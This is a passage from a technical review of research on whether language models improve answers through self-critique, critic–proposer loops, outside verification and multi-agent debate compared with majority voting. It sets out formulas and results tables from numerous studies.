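The illustration may be too pessimistic about *s*. Suppose that when the critic flags an answer, the proposer just tries the question again, with the same chance *p* of success as before. Then *r* = *p* and *s* = 1 − *p*, and the expected gain on that question is *p*(1 − *p*)(*d* − *f*). This is positive whenever the critic flags wrong answers more often than right ones, however good the proposer is. With *p* at 0.9 on every question, even the critic with 10% false alarms would raise accuracy to 94.5%. So critique can lower accuracy only if the critic is worse than chance on some questions, or if its objections leave the proposer less likely to be right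 than a fresh attempt would.

Objections could well do that, since a proposer that has just read a confident account of its mistake is not starting afresh. Reitich found a similar effect when Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included material Mistral had written to help with the task.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models check their own reasoning. Across all checks, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and 25.1% of right ones. By the end of the process, they had corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and changed 3.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones. If those two rates held for every proposer, the process would raise accuracy for those that start below about 73% and lower it for those that start above.

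False alarms also became much more common in later rounds, contrary to the assumption of constant rates. Selection may explain part of this, because an answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it. The correct answers that remain are mostly ones the model has already doubted or has just produced.

### When checking is easier than producing

Tasks differ in how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. To check a finished Sudoku, a critic must confirm only that the grid keeps the original clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit once, while filling in the grid may take a long search. A program with tests is even easier to check because a computer can run the tests, but passing them shows only that the program works in the cases they cover.

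Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it by comparing the chance that a single generated answer is right with the chance that a verifier picks a right answer out of several. The gap is positive if the verifier does better. Under this definition a majority vote counts as a verifier, so a positive gap doesn't prove that the verifier examined the reasoning.

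*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) compared 37 models on nine kinds of task and calculated how much accuracy would rise if a solver kept trying until a verifier accepted an answer. The gains were largest for mathematics problems, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT. They were smaller for questions about specialised science or general knowledge, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as a solver. Matrix multiplication also gained less, since the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again; a faster random check exists, but a model would have to know it and use it. Verifiers were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, so *d* depends on how similar the two agents are.

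If neither agent knows a fact, a critic working from memory can only guess. It is no more likely to flag wrong answers than right ones, so *d* equals *f* and fresh attempts do not raise accuracy on average. But a model can partly know a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. With too little training, the models could neither recognise a correct statement nor produce the answer themselves. They learned to recognise it first, and with enough training they could usually do both.

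GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The models reached the stage where they could both produce and recognise the answer earlier for stock-index prices, which many texts mention, than for basketball scores. They never fully reached it for winning lottery numbers. In the middle stage, a critic could reject a wrong answer that the proposer cannot replace, so *d* would be high and *r* low.

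Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and continued the training. The models then produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A critic in this state would accept an outdated answer as correct, even though it would give the current one if asked directly.

### A perfect verifier

If a verifier identifies every right answer and the loop leaves those answers alone, *k* is 1. The limit is then *c*/*c*, or 100%, for any repair rate above zero:

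*A*ₜ = 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵗ(1 − *A*₀)

With a repair rate of 20%, a proposer that starts at 70% reaches 76% after one round and about 97% after ten. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by stopping on each question once the model got it right, and the formula again matched the measured curves. The result doesn't require a written critique, because a proposer that guesses repeatedly will eventually find the right answer if it has some chance each time, and the verifier prevents later rounds from changing it.

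Knowing that an answer is wrong may not help much with finding a better one. Tao and colleagues told five models from 2024 and early 2025 whether their answers to four-option mathematics questions were right. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers but corrected only 17% to 41% of the wrong ones. Ruling out the first choice and guessing among the other three would have corrected 33%. GPT-4o did no better than that, and two other models did much worse.

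The climb to 100% also depends on the repair rate staying the same, which is unlikely when some questions are harder than others. If there are 100 wrong answers, and each round the proposer repairs 40% of the fixable ones but can never repair 50 of them, the first round fixes 20 of the 100, the second 12 of the remaining 80, and the third about 7 of the remaining 68. The repair rate falls from 20% to 15% and then to under 11%, and 50 answers are never fixed. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) accounts for such differences by giving each question its own rates.

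These differences can be large in code repair. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* examines how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised programs in response to feedback. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one other first attempt at the same task had passed. More than half of the total improvement came in the first round of revision. Among the programs that never recovered, about 38% remained the same wrong program for ten attempts. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) also reports several programming problems that no tested model solved, even after four rounds of repair.

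In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, showing the models the full history of their revisions did not improve recovery overall, and it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points on the hardest set of problems.

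## Can a model improve its reasoning by criticising its own work?

A model that criticises its own work has no new information and the same habits that produced its first answer. If its second answer is better, either rereading exposed something it had missed while writing, or having another try helped. The first experiments on self-refinement reported large gains, but within months other researchers had traced much of the gain on reasoning tasks to causes other than criticism.

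### Early gains and the reply to them

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Several of the tasks had no single right answer, such as replying in a conversation or inventing an acronym. GPT-4's score on conversation rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but these figures are the shares of head-to-head comparisons won by its first drafts and its revised replies, so equal quality would have put both at 50%. GPT-4 gained less on making programs faster, rising from 27.3% to 36.0%.

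The content of the feedback mattered more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a review to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with no feedback. When the task was to make programs faster, the scores under the same three conditions were 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%.

Mathematics scores hardly improved, with gains of 0 to 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on the solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

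Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined intrinsic self-correction, where no such source exists. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. Some earlier studies had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. Huang and colleagues ran the loop both with and without this check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on grade-school word problems, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and on questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA).

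| Model and test | First answer | Loop stops at the right answer | Two rounds without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Stopping the loop when the answer is correct gives it a perfect verifier, which would let even random guessing improve the score. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, close to the 89.7% in the table.

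Without help, GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on the same questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that a request to review the answer pushes the model towards one of them. They also tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4 Turbo. All three lowered its accuracy on word problems, though the mildest lowered it by only half a point, or one question out of 200.

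Huang and colleagues found a different problem in one of the Self-Refine tasks, writing a sentence that includes 20 to 30 given words. Madaan and colleagues had reported that refinement raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. But the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did, so the model received better instructions along with the criticism. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in a single call. Refining those answers took seven calls and lowered the score to 75.1%.

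Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no study in which a model successfully corrected its own work on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted language model. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks unusually suited to it.

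### The same mistake in two places

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by planting identical mistakes in two places. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The sentence "The answer is 3" appears either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model responds to.

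Tsui's measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each version:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in its own text) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's text)

A model that recovers from 50% of mistakes in the user's text and 20% of the same mistakes in its own has a blind spot of 60%, because its recovery rate is 60% lower for its own text. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 word problems with an error planted in the worked solution, and 448 harder problems with real errors from model-written solutions.

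The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Only a few commercial models allow a tester to write the beginning of their reply. Among these, Tsui measured a blind spot of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the open models' average blind spot by 89.3%, and "But" and "However" had smaller effects. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these mistakes.

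This is a reason to give the draft to a critic in a fresh context, where the harness can present it as someone else's text. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may benefit from this. A critic that sees only the question and one draft also has no other agents' answers to copy.

But the benefit may be much smaller on real mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as outside text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. Phan and colleagues found the same difference between planted errors and models' own errors.

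The two versions of the test differ in where the mistake appears in the conversation, as well as in who seems to have made it. After "The answer is 3", the model's own reply looks finished, so the model will most likely stop. If the mistake is in the user's message, the model still has to write a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the position. A self-refinement loop already asks the model to review its draft in a new reply, so it may avoid part of the blind spot.

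### Where the blind spot comes from

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in fine-tuning. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In five common collections of instructions and answers, the median example had none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write or choose answers for fine-tuning prefer ones without mistakes, so an ordinary model is rarely fine-tuned on answers in which a mistake is followed by its correction.

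To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical problems, apparently because it had learned a habit of correcting itself.

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The average difference in their internal activity between the two versions of the test gave a direction that represents whose turn the text belongs to. Shifting the activity towards the "user" side made the models correct more mistakes in their own text, including on problem sets not used to find the direction. "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it must work in another way.

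Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause instead. In their theory, the blind spot appears when ρ, a measure of how strongly an early error grows as the model writes, is at least 1. A word like "Wait" works if the size of its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But when ρ is at least 1, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would work. The formula therefore can't explain why "Wait" works better than "But", and Tsui's training experiment is much stronger evidence.

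Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and a few did slightly better on mistakes in their own text. The blind spot is therefore a weaker argument for a separate critic when the proposer is a reasoning model. Adding "Wait" brought ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts. For example, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on problems with planted mistakes from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

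### People and their own arguments

People also judge an argument differently when they think it is someone else's. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that people are lazy when they produce arguments and vigilant when they evaluate other people's. In their theory, which *Social Reasoning in Machines* summarises, this divides the work efficiently, because a person offers the first argument that seems good enough and improves it only if somebody objects.

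Trouche and co-authors tested this in 2016 with a design much like Tsui's. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. They then judged explanations presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't notice the trick, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their answer had been wrong, so the extra strictness was partly justified.

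Groups can benefit from this strictness. About 10% of individuals solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, compared with 70% to 80% of small groups, if at least one member has the right idea. A model that criticises itself has no other member to supply that idea.

### Tasks where a second look helps

The newer studies examine when self-correction works rather than whether it works at all. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) tested five models on logic, reasoning, expert knowledge and word games. The models revised their answers without tools or outside feedback.

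The clearest gains came on SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. As with Sudoku, a solution is much easier to check than to find. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
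| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 |

DeepSeek V3.1's score on the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, but Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost about a point on the multiple-choice questions. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily a solver could check an answer to each task. The average gain tended to be larger on tasks that were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65.

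On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of its right answers and repaired about 74% of its wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, its accuracy rose slightly, from 11% to 13.5%, but it kept only 23% of its right answers and repaired 12% of its wrong ones. Whether its second answer was right had little to do with whether the first was, which looks more like guessing again than like criticism.

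Gemini Pro, a reasoning model, improved only from 34.2% to 35.4% on that exam. It corrected 16% of its wrong answers but made 27% of its right ones wrong. Reasoning models usually do some checking before they answer, and Stav and colleagues suggest that this leaves less for a second check to fix.

The experiments didn't compare revision with using the same amount of computation on fresh attempts. The SAT results show that models can use a check they are able to carry out, but in practice a developer would check SAT solutions with a simple program, which is instant and makes no mistakes.

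### When to accept a revision

Zhang's study of September 2026 is broader, covering 29 open models, some trained for reasoning, in 82 combinations of model and test. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on word problems, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, in which the model judges whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. At the extremes, on Corr2Cause, one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rose from 56% to 84%, while another, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fell from 82% to 40%.

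Because revision can greatly help or harm accuracy, Zhang tested a gate, a small program that decides whether to request a revision. It uses only information available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with the gate. On Corr2Cause, the gate blocked every useful revision by Qwen3-Coder-30B, leaving its accuracy at 56%.

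Even when Zhang chose one of three policies for each combination (never revise, always revise, or use the gate), the chosen policy scored below the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the gate was always tested on questions outside its training data.

The reasoning models didn't follow one pattern either. A 32-billion-parameter model from the R1 family improved its accuracy on word problems from 87.2% to 90.3%, while an 8-billion-parameter one fell from 85.4% to 83.6% on the yes/no questions. On word problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but replaced 31 correct ones with wrong ones. About half of its first attempts had hit a 1,024-token limit, so the second round also gave it more tokens to reason with. Zhang tested no commercial frontier models.

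### When the answer was only unreadable

Most tests use a program to find the final answer in a model's text. If the model solves the price problem correctly but runs out of tokens before stating "96", the program marks it wrong. A revision that states "96" then counts as a repair, although the reasoning hasn't changed.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much this matters. They split each change in accuracy into three parts:

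total change = change among readable answers + gain from answers that became readable − loss from answers that became unreadable

The main experiments in their July 2026 paper used models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters, with reasoning mode switched off. Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 0.7 of those points came from answers that were readable both times. Gemma-4-12B gained up to 4 points on three tests without changing any readable answers.

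The wording of the prompts could reverse the result. The 2-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points on MMLU when it revised using prompts that often led to cut-off answers, but gained 8.0 points with repaired prompts. In both cases, formatting problems accounted for more than the whole change.

Because an answer may become readable and better at the same time, Chen and colleagues also kept the reasoning the models had already written and forced them to finish with a valid answer, such as a single letter. In the eight cases with the most unreadable answers, this removed a median of 71% of the apparent gain or loss that the readable answers didn't explain. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. The rest could be real improvement, or the forced ending could have prompted the model to reconsider.

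Among readable answers, models with 4 billion parameters or more rarely changed their answers. The main exception was on TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, where the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3 points. The two smallest models did change their answers, and in five of six cases the changes did more harm than good.

Chen and colleagues also tried two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Accuracy rose by 8 to 27.5 points in five tests, but there was no net change among readable answers. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the models would correct themselves under better conditions.

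These findings cast doubt on one of Zhang's striking results, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17% to 43% on word problems. Meta reported about 85% for this model on the same test when it wrote out its steps. A first score of 17% suggests that the model left out its steps or gave answers that the program couldn't read. The revision may have fixed one of these problems without any criticism of the reasoning.

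### Refining the samples or drawing more

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines self-criticism with voting. A model writes eight independent solutions, then revises each over four rounds. In each round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises the result and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight resulting answers selects the final one.

Their argument for refining is that extra samples soon repeat one another. They grouped solutions to problems from the AIME competition by similarity of wording and meaning. Two samples contained about 1.2 distinct groups on average, and 32 samples only about 2.5. This measure could miss important differences, since two solutions may read almost alike but disagree at the decisive step.

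The researchers tested four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, in August 2026. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the method beat a vote over eight plain samples every time:

| Model | Vote over 8 samples | Refine 8 samples, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0 | 81.6 |

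Both methods get eight samples, but refining uses more computation. It takes 8 calls for the first solutions and 3 × 4 × 8 = 96 more, for a total of 104, while the other method takes only 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this difference. A vote over about a hundred samples would be a fairer baseline, but the experiments don't include one.

Criticism also accounts for only a small part of the gain. When the researchers had Qwen2.5-1.5B correct its solutions without a critique, it still scored 55.6%. The critique added 2.4 points, out of a total gain of 28.6 over voting. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it added 1.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from continuing and rewriting, which may include finishing incomplete solutions and stating answers more clearly.

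### Feedback from outside

A test suite, search engine or solver can provide evidence that helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones, which a model's own review often lacks. This makes the break-even condition easier to meet, because the proposer can leave an answer alone when the check passes. The feedback can also help the proposer correct a wrong answer. A failed test gives the input on which a program broke, and a search result may contain the missing fact.

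Developers have largely moved to feedback from outside the model. For *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that improve themselves or their outputs. They report that almost every new system there bases its critique on an outside signal, and that papers on unaided self-correction have become rare. For example, some systems run a database query and return the error message to the model. Others pass a plan to a program that reports which step breaks a rule, and still others check a medical summary with a detector for invented statements.

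The three researchers based "almost every" on their reading of the papers, not on a count. Their sample also favours recent work, and one person sorted the papers into categories. Still, the trend is consistent with the experiments, including their own on unreadable answers.

Outside checks are harder to find for work such as translation, where no program can decide whether a sentence is right. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and less reliably made the translation more faithful to the original. The revised texts moved towards the reviser's own style, whether or not style was the draft's problem.

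## Does debate among agents do better than a vote?

Agents in a debate read each other's answers, so one may notice a mistake that another would miss when reviewing its own draft. But a debate also collects many answers to one question, which can raise accuracy even if no agent reads another's. To find out whether the discussion itself helps, researchers compare debates with votes among agents that never communicate.

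### The protocol and its early success

The protocol that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023 is still the standard one. Agents answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again for one or more rounds, after which a program takes the most common answer. Three agents and two rounds, a common setting in early work, produce six answers. (Some researchers count the first answers as round one and others start counting after them, so "two rounds" can mean different amounts of work.)

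Du and colleagues reported clear gains from debate over a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies, using models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Liang and co-authors had two opposing debaters argue before a judge, and worried that models settle on one solution too early unless something pushes them to disagree. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) credit both designs with better results on complex and counter-intuitive problems. Many variations followed, and their designers often compared them with a single answer from one agent.

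### Counting the answers

Comparing a debate with a single agent's answer is unfair because the debate uses several times as much computation. If nine agents independently answer a question with two options, and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 73% of the time. Three agents debating for three rounds also produce nine answers, so if the debate raises accuracy on such questions from 60% to 73%, it does no better than a vote among nine independent agents could have done.

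Nine votes are also cheaper than nine turns in a debate, because debaters have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent samples would use the same number of tokens as a debate:

samples = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds including the first answers, and *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the prompt it reads. Each agent reads only the previous round's messages. For three agents and three rounds, the total is 9 + 12*r*. If the answer is as long as the question, the debate costs as much as 15 samples, and if the answer is much longer, nearly 21. (The formula counts reading and writing equally, although developers usually pay less for tokens a model reads.)

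*Think More or Read More?* (2026) includes a theorem comparing debate with voting when each agent has a fixed number of tokens. Every message an agent reads leaves fewer tokens for its own reasoning, so voting is at least as accurate as debate unless the messages enable an agent to solve problems that it couldn't solve by thinking longer.

Whether a multi-agent system comes out ahead often depends on the baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a result for repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the system did not beat repeated sampling.

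### Five agents on seven benchmarks

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of discussion. They had five copies of a model answer each question and took a vote, then let the copies debate and took a second vote. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, everyday knowledge, likely continuations of a described situation, and predicting which of two replies people preferred. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

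| Model | Single agent | Two-round debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The vote needed only the five initial answers, while the debate needed ten more. Longer debates did worse, with averages falling to 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama after five rounds.

Arithmetic strongly affects the Qwen result, because the vote scored 99% there and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's debate and vote were effectively tied, averaging 73.4% and 73.2%. Llama's vote still led without arithmetic, 69.7% to 67.2%. So voting didn't win everywhere, but the debates tripled the number of answers without reliably improving the scores. Choi and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the benchmarks, and its vote and two-round debate scored within half a point of each other on both.

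### Why the average belief doesn't move

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total count. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer.

An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads the answers of five peers, who are also right 60% of the time, and adds them to its counts. On average, three of the five are right, so the counts become 6 and 4, and the agent's belief in the right answer is still 60%. The belief rises to 80% if all five are right and falls to 40% if only one is, but its average over all cases is 60%.

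More generally, let *S* be the total of the agent's counts, *p* its belief in the right answer, *n* the number of answers it reads and *q* the average chance that those answers are right. Its expected belief afterwards is

E[*p*′] = (*Sp* + *nq*) / (*S* + *n*)

This is a weighted average of *p* and *q*, so it equals *p* whenever the peers are as good as the agent. A quantity whose expected next value is its current value is called a martingale. By the same formula, an agent gains from stronger peers and loses from weaker ones.

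The final vote can become less accurate even when the average agent doesn't. All the agents have read the same five answers, so their next answers tend to be right or wrong together, and a vote works best when errors are independent. In the example, agents are right 60% of the time on average both before and after one round of reading, but the accuracy of their vote falls from 68.3% to 66.7%.

In this model, agents copy answers and give each one equal weight, whatever the reasons behind it, so a careful calculation has no more influence than a guess. Real agents can read the reasons, and experiments are needed to establish how much they use them. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts. But accuracy could also stay flat with real criticism, if agents talk each other out of right answers about as often as wrong ones.

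### Giving right answers more weight

Debate improves the average belief only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first used an answer key to make any agent that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, but nobody has an answer key in practice. They then used the majority answer as a substitute. In one version, agents that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers. In another, each agent adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised the two-round average to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

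Confidence could also give some answers more weight. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads three right answers and two wrong ones, and each right answer adds 1.5 to its count instead of 1. The counts become 7.5 and 4, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65%. If the wrong answers had the extra weight instead, that belief would fall to 55%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. In their model, each answer comes with a stated confidence, which determines how much it adds to the count. If all agents are alike, all read one another, and more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer never falls and sometimes rises.

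Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold automatically. It could be especially likely to fail on a question like the one about the price, because agents may state the tempting wrong answer most confidently. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence that other agents state.

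They also made the agents' starting answers more varied by drawing ten samples and choosing five with as many different answers as possible, instead of using five random samples. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama, but this change doesn't help the agents recognise the right answer.

With both changes, debate beat an ordinary vote on all eight test sets, by an average of 2.4 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. But the comparison wasn't equal, because the debate used about 30 answers per question and its agents had received extra training, partly on the same benchmarks. Agents trained to pick the best answer, with no reward for accurate confidence, scored 2.0 and 1.3 points lower than the full method. Rewarding accurate confidence therefore seems to help debaters, but a vote over 30 answers from the trained models might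 have done as well as the debate.

Reasons can also give an answer more weight if the other agents can check them. An agent that doubts "100, 120, 96" can redo the calculation, and it can disprove the claim that the two percentages cancel by trying a single price. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) studied debates on logic puzzles, where agents can test a proposed solution against the clues. The accuracy of the agents' majority answer rose by 52% on small puzzles and 32% on larger ones. Success depended mostly on how well the agents reasoned and how diverse they were. These gains don't come from an equal-budget comparison, but they are larger than one would expect from copying alone.

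### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proved that debate is right more often than a vote on the agents' first answers. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, but the two theorems start from different assumptions about how agents read each other's answers.

In the model of Hu and colleagues, an agent doesn't count answers. It considers several interpretations of the problem and judges each by how well it explains everything the agents wrote. By Bayes' rule, its belief in an interpretation θ is proportional to

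P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response *n* | θ)

In the price example, the wrong interpretation is that both percentages apply to the same price, and the right one is that the second applies to the raised price. Suppose an agent considers them equally likely at first. Three peers write "unchanged", and each of these responses is three times as likely under the wrong interpretation. A fourth writes out the calculation, which is 20 times as likely under the right one. The odds in favour of the right interpretation are 20 to 3 × 3 × 3, or 20 to 27, so the agent gives it a 43% chance despite a three-to-one majority against it. If the calculation were 30 times as likely under the right interpretation, the agent would favour it.

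The theorem requires at least one such seed, a first response that fits the true interpretation better than any other. It also assumes that the responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. In the example, if two of the three peers had copied the first, their responses would add no evidence, and the odds should be 20 to 3, or 87%, for the right interpretation. An agent that treats the copies as independent stays at 43%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when agents copy each other or share strong biases. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes how correlated responses can entrench a shared mistake, while diverse ones can strengthen the right interpretation.

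Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, reconcile the two theorems by applying them to different situations. Debate has no average effect when similar agents exchange answers symmetrically, but it helps when some response is informative enough to deserve more weight. Both theorems can therefore be correct, and neither establishes how often real debates fall into each situation. Hu and colleagues' theorem also compares a whole debate with a vote over its first round, which takes much less computation.

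### Tests at equal budgets

The largest equal-budget comparison, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. It compared a three-round debate among three agents, counting their first answers as the first round, with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each task had 100 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the models.

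| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Word problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on three of the four tasks. Compared with a vote among nine answers, it tied on three tasks and lost on everyday knowledge. Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but the debaters also read each other's messages, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

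Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debates look worse than they are. A long debate may fill the context window and leave no room for a final answer, and the scoring program then counts the empty answer as wrong. The fault affected five models that write long chains of thought, and it made debate appear 1.8 points worse than voting across all models and tasks. The difference disappeared with larger context windows.

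In the debates, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, and further rounds added nothing.

### Mixed and uniform teams

When most of the first answers were wrong, teams of different models overturned the majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. This fits the idea that different models make different mistakes, so an agent in the minority is more likely to contribute something useful.

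But extra votes also overturn wrong majorities. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being right and the first three produce a wrong majority. If six more independent answers are added, the majority of nine will be right about 49% of the time, even though no agent has persuaded another. A mixed team should therefore be compared with a vote among nine answers drawn from the same mixture of models.

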